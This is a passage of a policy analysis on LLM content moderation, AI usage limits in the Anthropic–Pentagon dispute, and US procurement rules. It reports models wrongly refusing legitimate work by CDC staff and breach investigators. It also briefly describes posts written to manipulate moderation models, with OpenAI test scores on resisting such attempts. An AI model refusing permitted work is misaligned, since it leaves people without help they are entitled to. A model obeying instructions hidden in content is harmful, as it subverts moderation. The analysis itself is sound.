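Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to moderation in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. The two papers share a lead author, so the second is not independent support for the first. They point out that a platform's rules may rank below instructions from the model's developer, which the platform may not be able to see, so a moderator who thinks she is writing a hard rule is adding one instruction to several. They also expect communities to reword their guidelines so that a model can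 apply them well, and the technology to gradually shape the rules as a result.

### Why rare violations produce mostly false alarms

Take a platform with 10 million posts a day and a model that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts. If b is the share of posts that violate the rule, the share of flags that are right is

0.95b / (0.95b + 0.01(1 − b)).

If 5% of 10 million posts violate the rule, the model catches 475,000 of the 500,000 violations. It also flags 95,000 of the 9.5 million innocent posts, so 83% of its flags are right. If only 0.1% violate the rule, the model catches 9,500 of the 10,000 violations and flags 99,900 innocent posts, so about 9% of its flags are right. The model's error rates are the same in both cases, but violations are much rarer in the second.

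The lower figure is more realistic for many kinds of harm. In the first quarter of 2025, bullying made up 0.07% to 0.08% of the content people viewed on Facebook, and violent and graphic material about 0.09%, according to Meta figures that TechRound reported. These are shares of views, not posts, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they suggest the order of magnitude.

This makes narrow new categories riskier than they appear. Platforms usually write rules for common problems first, so fewer posts will tend to break the rules they add later. A team that saw 83% of its flags confirmed under the first rule could easily expect the same of the tenth. If only 0.1% of posts broke the tenth rule, the model could match that figure only by flagging no more than about 0.019% of innocent posts, or one in 5,300.

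In the rarer case, moderators who spend 30 seconds on each flag need about 912 hours a day, or 114 eight-hour shifts, to check them all, and they dismiss nine flags out of ten. Automation bias may lead them to accept a wrong flag that looks plausible. If the software deletes flagged posts without a check, it removes 99,900 innocent posts a day.

OpenAI's internal practice of running small, fast classifiers first and giving Safety Reasoner only what they select suggests a partial solution. Suppose a second model with the same error rates reads the 109,400 flagged posts, and its errors are independent of the first model's. It flags 9,025 violations and 999 innocent posts, so 90% of the remaining flags are right, but it misses another 475 violations. In practice, two models trained on similar text will misread many of the same jokes, and the gain will be smaller.

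In Meta's own tests, its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting against violating content, and found 10% more violations. Unnamed employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because an average over all languages can improve while results in the smaller ones get worse. The number of mistakes can also rise while the rate falls. For example, a team that makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10% wrong makes 100 mistakes, while a model with a rate 13% lower makes 174 if it takes 2,000 decisions. Meta would have to publish results by language and category, with the number of decisions, before outsiders could tell whether either has happened.

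### Posts written to influence the verdict

A moderation model reads posts by people who want a particular verdict. Like an agent that reads documents, it receives its rules and the post as one body of text, so it can treat part of the post as an instruction.

OpenAI ran chat-style tests in which the user tried to make the model break an instruction in its system message. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 72.8% for keeping to the instruction and the smaller one 51.2%, while the general models they were built from scored 78.0% and 63.9%. OpenAI does not know why the specialised models tended to do worse. The tests didn't involve moderation verdicts, so they don't show how many harmful posts would get through. Still, a platform should not assume that a model built for moderation resists manipulation better than an ordinary one.

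People who break the rules also change how they write after a post is removed, while innocent users have no reason to. A catch rate measured on ordinary posts will therefore overstate the rate for determined offenders, but the rate of false flags will stay the same. If the catch rate in the 0.1% example falls from 95% to 60%, the share of flags that are correct falls from about 9% to under 6%.

When a model judges whole accounts, hostile users have more places to put text meant to manipulate it, because they also write the user name and the biography. But a moderation model needs very few privileges. If it has no tools and the software accepts only the two permitted words from it, a hostile post can at worst cause a wrong label.

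Some volunteer moderators prefer to keep their prompts secret so that people can't word their posts to evade them. This may help for a while, but honest users then can't find out what the rule is, and nobody outside the moderation team can see when it has widened.

### When a government wants the category

The same model can sort posts by any rule, whoever wrote the rule. A model used to list scams will list people who criticised the army if it is given a rule against insulting the army. If the input included their names, countries and recent posts, the police could use that list without further work. A keyword filter finds only the critics who use the expected words. A language model can also find some who express themselves indirectly, but it will wrongly list people who were quoting, joking or disagreeing.

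In the documented cases from 2026, platforms removed accounts at politically sensitive times. In the days before the second round of Brazil's presidential election, Instagram restricted or removed accounts that supported President Lula da Silva, who went on to win. Meta said that most account removals in Brazil followed court orders or electoral rules, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which cites the Guardian. In the United States, a suspension left an account of No Kings, a movement opposed to President Trump, offline shortly before the midterm elections. Meta denies that it enforces its rules according to political affiliation.

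*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold. Part of the increase could come from more people knowing about the group, and its count doesn't separate mistakes by a model from decisions by a person or a court.

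These cases show how hard it is to establish why an account disappeared. The cause may have been a court order, a rule that someone widened, or a misreading by the model, and each calls for a different remedy. Arab48 reports that even Meta's employees have trouble telling, because language models work alongside older algorithms and thousands of constantly changing variables affect the result. None of the cases shows a state running a moderation model to watch its citizens.

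A court order names an account or a post and carries a judge's signature, so somebody can contest it. If an official instead persuades a platform to add a line to its policy, that line applies to everyone and may leave no public trace. It may also apply in other countries. Neumann and colleagues expect multinational companies to apply one government's requirements widely to avoid maintaining several versions.

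### What flexible rules are good for

These problems don't justify going back to rules that take months to change. With a language model, a platform can describe a new kind of fraud in a paragraph and start catching it the same day, while a classifier can't be trained until enough people have been cheated to supply examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subjects too nuanced for small classifiers, risks with few labelled samples, and cases where an explainable label matters more than speed.

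Flexibility can also narrow moderation. A platform that discovers it has been removing photographs posted by breast cancer patients can add an exemption the same day. According to TechRound, Meta has used language models to take posts out of its moderation queues when the models rated them harmless with high confidence.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, is interested in using language models for moderation but wary of how companies will use them. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists possible benefits including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, improved moderation in less common languages and less distressing work for human reviewers. Its concerns include bias, invented content, difficulty with sarcasm and coded language, and whether people can rely on such a system in a crisis. The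 Board has had confidential early access to Meta's system and is still asking the public how best to test and audit such systems.

A thousand human moderators will interpret the same rule in many ways, so a user's result depends on who reviews their content. A model applies the rule more consistently, but if it misinterprets the rule, the mistake affects the whole platform at once.

### Versions, test posts and appeals

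The easiest check is a dated record of every change. It has to cover the threshold, the action that follows a flag, the information about the account and the model itself, since a change to any of these can widen enforcement while the policy text stays the same. If every verdict carries a version number, a moderator reviewing a post removed on 3 June can apply the rules in force that day. Neumann and colleagues recommend such versioning and note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires neither change logs nor a new evaluation when a system prompt changes. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency applies change controls to models, prompts and data in a trial where language models evaluate procurement applications.

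The platform needs to test every rule change on a fixed set of posts with agreed labels, because a record of the change doesn't show its effect. Counting flags in this test is not sensitive enough to detect small changes. If an edit raises the share of innocent posts flagged from 1% to 1.2%, a test with 2,000 innocent posts will show about 24 flags instead of 20, which could easily be chance. On the live platform, the same edit would flag almost 20,000 more innocent posts a day.

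A better method is to run the old and new policies on the same posts and read the posts whose labels change. Because the model's labels can vary between runs, the platform should first run the old policy twice. If 150 of 50,000 labels change between those two runs and 170 change after the edit, the edit did very little. If 2,000 change after the edit, someone should read a sample of those posts before the new version goes live. The platform should also compare the new version with the one management originally approved. Otherwise, a series of small edits will each pass, even if together they change the policy substantially.

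*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a tool for growing a test set while writing the prompt. In the study, people wrote a policy that had to allow criticism but filter out personal attacks, slurs and serious unverified allegations. The tool generated more examples and let them explore cases similar to one the model had got wrong. A growing test set helps find new mistakes, but results from different months are comparable only on posts that were in the set throughout, so a platform needs to keep a fixed core of posts.

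*CaseLaw* replaces much of the written policy with precedents. The system compares a new post with a library of 40,000 judged cases and retrieves the 16 most similar. Each one that is close enough counts as a vote for its own label, and if none is, a person decides. An auditor can see which cases produced a verdict, and this record is more dependable than a written reason that the model may have invented. In Xiaohongshu's own test, precision reached 86.8% and recall 90.1% in the best categories. But relabelling cases changes the policy and is as easy as editing a sentence, so the library also needs versions and test posts.

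Appeals reveal mistakes that no test set contains, but only a few of them. Suppose users appeal 5% of the 99,900 innocent posts removed in the base-rate example, and reviewers restore 80% of those. The 3,996 restored posts are 4% of the posts removed by mistake. A manager who counts only successful appeals will therefore underestimate errors by a factor of 25. She can get a better estimate by having people check a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed.

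Neumann, Turk and colleagues want models only to assist human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for a removal. Large platforms probably can't afford to have a person decide every flag, but people could still decide appeals and account suspensions. Meta says users can appeal, but the employees who spoke to the Guardian said it had become much harder to reach anyone able to help.

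An appeal should go to a person, because the same model rereading the post under the same policy is likely to repeat its mistake. Human decisions on appeals can also serve as training data. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its moderation models partly on such decisions from earlier appeals. If a platform also hands its appeals to the model, it will have no new human decisions to train the model on or test it against.

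## Who decides the permitted uses: developers, defence departments and courts

A platform can widen its own moderation rules, but it is less clear who sets the rules for a military model. The developer has a usage policy, the defence department knows what its forces need, and the legislature makes the law that both must obey. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Defense Department failed to agree on who could limit the department's use of Claude, and the dispute went to two courts.

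The department wanted a contract that permitted any lawful use, while Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses even if they were lawful. The choice matters for scope creep in purpose because a use can only go beyond an approval that doesn't already cover every use.

### From a contract to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July its digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for defence work had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But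 it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, roughly the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for its staff. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, required every department contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" term.

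Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

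Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

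Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Michael had given the reasons for it in a four-page memo the day before. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in separate courts on 9 March. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that the company won a preliminary ruling in California on 26 March. On 8 April, judges in Washington declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing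 the military's AI supply during a war.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the department on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The rulings can coexist because the courts applied different laws.

| | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
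|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Final item in the list of harmful acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic's restrictions qualify? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The cause was the failed negotiation |
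| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

Both definitions begin with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and end with a catch-all. How much the catch-all covers can depend on whether it is read in light of the items before it. Suppose a landlord forbids tenants to "smash, deface or otherwise alter" the walls. A tenant who puts up a shelf has altered a wall, but whether she has broken the rule depends on whether "alter" has its ordinary meaning or covers only damage similar to smashing and defacing.

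Lin didn't find the question difficult under the California statute. She reasoned that an adversary who subverts a system acts covertly, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms in emails and in the press. In her view, a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting stubbornly on a contract term.

The appeals court read the other statute's catch-all in its ordinary sense. According to the National Law Review, the majority reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, that this training changes how the product works, and that changing how a product works means manipulating it. "Manipulate" appears twice in the definition and doesn't always imply bad intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but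 held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The difference in wording doesn't explain everything in the table, since both courts applied the same Constitution. Lin pointed to Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and to Michael's friendly email, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, noted that the department had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and broken with the company only when it refused a term the department considered essential.

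Part of the disagreement probably comes from the courts having judged different bans. The Washington case concerned the exclusion of Claude from the department's own systems and from contractors' work for it. The refusal of a contract term explains that exclusion quite well. Lin had to judge a wider ban, under which a company that sells boots to the army could not use Claude even for its accounts. The refusal doesn't explain that ban, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

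The judges also differed over procedure. Both statutes required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin found no sign that he had considered any, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier. She also noted that the department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written it instead, while negotiating with the company he was assessing. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every system that used Claude.

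### What Anthropic could do to a model in use

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. If true, this would be a serious reason not to buy from Anthropic, whatever the contract terms. But in the California case, the government dropped its claim that the company had access to deployed models.

According to the undisputed evidence before Lin, once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it can't alter it, shut it down or see what people ask it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

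Anthropic's two prohibitions therefore worked only if people at the department obeyed them.

In the appeals court's ruling, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He cited tasks that Claude had declined for government users, and reasoned that a defence system built on a later version might "fail to engage". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push out updates. Anthropic had resolved the cases in which Claude declined tasks.

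The two courts considered different limits. Lin found that Anthropic's two red lines existed only in its usage policy, while the majority in Washington thought they could become trained refusals in the next version of Claude. Developers do train models to decline tasks, so this is possible, but it is a prediction about Anthropic's future conduct. Any other developer could also train its models to refuse such uses, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

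### The dissent, and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the catch-all too broadly. She said "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, in keeping with the words around it. Otherwise the references to sabotage and malice would add nothing, since every act of sabotage also manipulates a product in the broad sense. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

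She was also concerned that if another contractor enforced a lawful restriction in good faith and the secretary disliked it, the contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." She didn't believe Congress had intended this when it passed a law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

Lawyers who advise contractors have easily found examples of companies that the majority's reading might cover. The National Law Review's account mentions a software company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and a developer who can push updates to an application. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask about a logistics firm that won't send its employees into a war zone without sufficient protection. The majority's reading doesn't automatically make every contractor a risk, because the secretary would still have to find that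 there was a significant risk and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But those findings protect a contractor only if judges examine them closely, and in this case the majority gave the secretary considerable latitude.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It objected, among other things, that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, also urged a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the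 government replied that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, and full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but a dissent and a conflicting ruling in California improve Anthropic's chances.

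Another National Law Review article advises contractors to treat the Washington designation as in force for now, despite the permanent injunction in California. A rehearing may come too late to make much difference to the department's own systems. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to finish that month.

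Even if Anthropic won completely, the department would not have to accept its limits. Lin wrote that the department may choose any AI supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The litigation will settle how much a developer can lose by refusing a use. A developer that risks only one contract can refuse more often than one that risks its business with every defence contractor.

### The case for limits set by the developer

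Anthropic's narrowest argument was that Claude, which it had trained and tested, could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not a criticism of how the department ran its operations. An aircraft manufacturer makes a similar claim when it states a maximum load, which few people would call a veto over the air force.

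The argument about surveillance is different because the worry is that Claude might work well. Anthropic said that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a hypothetical case, an agency may lawfully read what people post in public. Reading the posts of a million people at ten minutes each would occupy 83 analysts for a year, so nobody has ever done it and no legislator has needed to forbid it. With a language model, the agency could do it in days without any change in the law, because the shortage of analysts that had largely prevented it would no longer matter.

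If a contract prohibits mass surveillance, an official who wants to analyse data on a million people has to request an exception or change the contract. Either step leaves a record and gives others a chance to object. If the contract allows any lawful use, he needs only a lawyer's opinion that the project is legal, and the project wouldn't count as scope creep because the original approval already covers it.

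The dispute itself is evidence for this. The department's demand became a matter of public argument only because a supplier refused it.

The argument has weak points, though. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, so it would have learned of a violation only if someone told it. The company also gave up most of its restrictions in private negotiations, with no more public debate than an any-lawful-use term would have brought. Amodei is unelected, and his company could add a third limit for bad reasons or drop the two it kept for good ones if it needed the money.

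### The case against a supplier that can restrict the system

Michael's March memo is best read as an argument about dependence. A commander has to know what a system will do when he needs it. If a model that helps direct missile defence refuses a request because it resembles a prohibited use, the incoming missile still arrives, and the supplier's good intentions don't protect the people below. On this view, a restriction is a hazard, like a faulty part, and a department that knows about it should remove it before a war starts.

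Testing would help, but it could miss rare refusals. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one military request in 10,000. A test with 5,000 requests has about a 39% chance of producing even one wrongful refusal. A department that makes a million requests a year would get about 100.

Written limits also leave doubt about what they cover. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop that use, and Amodei confirmed before the ban that the company had no objection to it. But an officer who hears that a supplier is asking questions may reasonably wonder whether it will object next time.

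Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer's institute, whose position is close to the administration's, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but holds that a company that accepts the business may not keep that control.

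The strongest part of the case is that Congress should set the limits. Voters can remove legislators, and legislators can question generals under oath, hear classified evidence and make rules that bind every supplier, whereas a developer's policy binds only its own customers. Anyone who thinks the military should never conduct mass surveillance of Americans ought to want a law against it, since a contract term stops applying when the department changes supplier, as it now has.

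An any-lawful-use term takes effect on the day the parties sign it, but Congress may need years to legislate on a technology that changes every few months. Until it does, the term permits any use that existing law doesn't prohibit. Congress may also decide to set no limit, but that decision would at least be made by the legislators responsible for it.

The argument also applies less well to Anthropic than to suppliers in general, because officials' actions suggest they did not expect sabotage. The department threatened to compel the company's services days before calling it a threat, and agencies later discussed working with it on Mythos, a newer model.

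The two arguments are largely compatible, because one concerns the contract and the other concerns control of the model. A department could agree in writing not to use a model for certain purposes, and the developer could agree never to interfere with a model it has delivered. Constantin describes a presidential memo of June 2026 that already imposes the second condition, forbidding suppliers to disable, degrade or modify a model that the military depends on without the government's prior approval. This addresses the fear of a change in the middle of an operation, but not refusals that the developer trained in before delivery, which the department would have to look for in its own tests. The memo also doesn't establish which uses are permitted.

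### OpenAI's different design, and Google's position

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement combined stated limits, filters that OpenAI runs itself, and OpenAI engineers on site. Anthropic had only its policy and the model's training to rely on. OpenAI's engineers may notice when people begin to use the model for something new, which makes this design better for detecting scope creep in purpose than a policy when the developer can't check whether people follow it.

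Procurement lawyers have doubted whether OpenAI could enforce the limits. Hegseth's instruction requires an any-lawful-use term in the same contracts. If a contract contains both that term and a list of limits, the parties can disagree about which prevails, and the department has its own lawyers to interpret the law. A limit that only repeats existing law would add no protection if the law changed. OpenAI's engineers might still object to a use, but the department had just acted against a supplier that refused.

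Amodei was harsher in an internal memo that the press obtained. According to Lin's ruling, he called OpenAI's reported safety layer "safety theater". His view deserves somewhat less weight because OpenAI was a rival that had just signed with the customer he was losing.

The appeals court held that Anthropic's training manipulated the product, even though Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model. By that reasoning, OpenAI's arrangement looks like a clearer case of manipulation, because OpenAI operates a filter that can block a soldier's request as he makes it. The department evidently trusts OpenAI, or at least prefers its terms. But the majority held that motive doesn't matter under the statute, so a later secretary who disliked one of OpenAI's filters could cite the Anthropic decision against the company. Any developer that keeps real control over the use of its model would face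 the same risk, while one that sets written limits but can't enforce them could at least try to argue that it had manipulated nothing.

Google supplied the first model on GenAI.mil, and Hegseth's instruction covers its contracts as well as everyone else's. At the February meeting he told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Competition of this kind weakens a developer's limits. If four companies sell similar models and three accept any lawful use, the fourth loses a customer by refusing, while the department is inconvenienced for some months.

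### When refusals stop legitimate work

Most refusals that trouble government users are unrelated to weapons or surveillance. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. However, an email during the contract talks still described the problem as "almost resolved".

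A public health agency could run into refusals because an epidemiologist and a poisoner might ask the same question about how a pathogen survives in water, and the model has only the text to judge by. A developer that sells to the public has to consider both kinds of user. Inside a public health agency, the balance is different. Suppose the staff ask 10,000 such questions a year and one of them has a bad purpose. A model that refuses 5% of the legitimate questions will turn away about 500 of them to stop at most one harmful request.

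People who defend computer systems have the same problem, often with less time. In July 2026, a model refused legitimate requests from investigators of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators have to read the intruder's commands and work out what they did, and a request to explain an attack can look very much like a request for help with one. Such refusals can favour the attacker, because he can look for a model that doesn't refuse, while an investigator may be limited to models her employer has approved. The intruder may also still be inside the system while she rewords her questions.

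These cases are evidence that more refusals don't always make a deployment safer, but they don't show that a developer should remove refusals wherever a customer asks. The CDC needed a model that would answer questions about disease, not one that would also help break into computers. An operator can describe its tasks, test the model on them before relying on it, and ask the developer to relax only the refusals that interfere with those tasks. If its staff have different needs, it can give the laboratory the less restricted version and keep the press office on the ordinary one.

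That takes patience from both sides, which the Washington ruling makes less likely. Katsas counted refusals of government tasks as support for the designation, although Anthropic had resolved them. A developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to remove refusals broadly, before any operator has worked out which ones its staff can do without.

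## Procurement and governance rules that fix the scope of a deployment

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over one contract term, but many other rules affect what an operator may do with a model. For scope creep, it matters whether a rule requires someone to write down the approved use, what has to happen when that use changes, and whom the rule binds. Most procurement rules bind suppliers, who change the models, but it is usually customers who change what people do with them.

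### What an American agency has to write down

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies, has issued three memoranda on AI since April 2025. One of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memo M-25-21; Vought, 2025), reserves the strictest duties for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health, public safety or critical infrastructure. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including those that involve safety-critical functions of infrastructure or limit the reach of protected speech. The duties apply even if a person oversees the decision.

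Before deploying a system for a high-impact use, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment records the intended purpose, the expected benefit, the data, the possible effects on the public and a schedule for reassessment. Somebody in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight and let affected people appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

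M-25-21 requires agencies to record the approved use, at least for high-impact AI. A "significant modification" includes a significant change in the context, scope or purpose of use, if it makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The impact assessment must state what reassessment will follow such a modification. This test suits gradual change because it compares current use with the last evaluation.

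These rules are weakest when a system starts out below the high-impact threshold. Suppose a federal agency that runs dams has the same assistant as the water utility, approved only to explain equipment manuals. That use isn't high-impact, so the agency doesn't need an impact assessment. If staff begin using the assistant to plan water releases, the use probably becomes high-impact, but the agency has no earlier assessment to compare it with. Agencies must list their AI uses at least once a year, so the inventory might reveal the change, but up to 12 months later. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to keep this inventory.

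A system can also become high-impact when its use stays the same but people review its output less. An agency can reasonably argue that a duty operator's judgement is the principal basis for a decision if he spends 15 minutes checking each plan, but once he spends only two, the principal basis is probably the plan itself. This scope creep in review changes the agency's legal duties, even though its paperwork stays the same.

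An agency can avoid the duties through a waiver or a pilot exemption. Its chief AI officer can waive a duty if complying would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, reassess it after significant changes and report it to OMB within 30 days. Pilot projects are exempt if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the officer certifies them. M-25-21 sets no maximum scale or duration, so an agency could keep a pilot exempt for a long time by repeatedly extending it.

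### What the buyer asks of the seller

The second memo, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers buying. It requires agencies to identify "reasonably foreseeable" uses before they buy and to judge whether any is likely to be high-impact. They must test the products on offer as far as practicable, and the contract must let them keep testing afterwards on data that the supplier can't see. The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts extended by options exercised since then.

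This produces a record of expected uses but doesn't limit the agency. A description as broad as "drafting, summarising and other staff support" covers nearly every use.

The memo is more specific about changes that the supplier makes. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, and that the supplier return to the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies should also consider requiring notice before a supplier adds AI features. Contracting officers can leave these terms out because they are only suggestions. The memo does not cover common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors, unless AI is their main purpose. OMB's example suggests that a word processor would be covered if staff came to use it mainly for its AI, but the agency would already have signed the contract by then.

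The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has gone further with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the supplier must provide commercially reasonable means of human oversight, intervention and traceability "for the contracted use case". This comes closest to fixing a scope of any binding American purchasing rule, because the duty makes little sense unless the contract describes a use, though the parties decide how precisely to describe it.

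Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause also requires notice of changes to the model, even from a contractor that only builds someone else's model into its product. Suppliers of systems that reason in steps or act as agents must give the agency a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail. A supplier that learns of a material violation has 72 hours to report it. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the government may suspend use of the model at any time, whereas a June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems.

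GSA's drafts moved away from unlimited use while the Pentagon was insisting on it. An early draft would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from this in June. A civilian agency under the new clause can therefore have a contract that limits a model to a fairly narrow use, while a military office's contract for the same model covers any lawful use.

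### Rules about truth and neutrality

The third OMB memo and the Pentagon guidance that implements it concern what a model says, not what it is used for. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memo M-26-04; Vought, 2025) implements a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". The language models that agencies buy must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and not slant their answers towards an ideology.

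For every purchase, the agency has to request the developer's usage policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, instructions for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. It can ask for more, including the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and any changes a reseller has made. The usage policy lists the uses the developer accepts, but the agency doesn't have to write down which uses it accepts itself. The optional disclosures are more useful against scope creep, because an agency that has the system prompt and the list of filters from the day of purchase can compare them with later versions.

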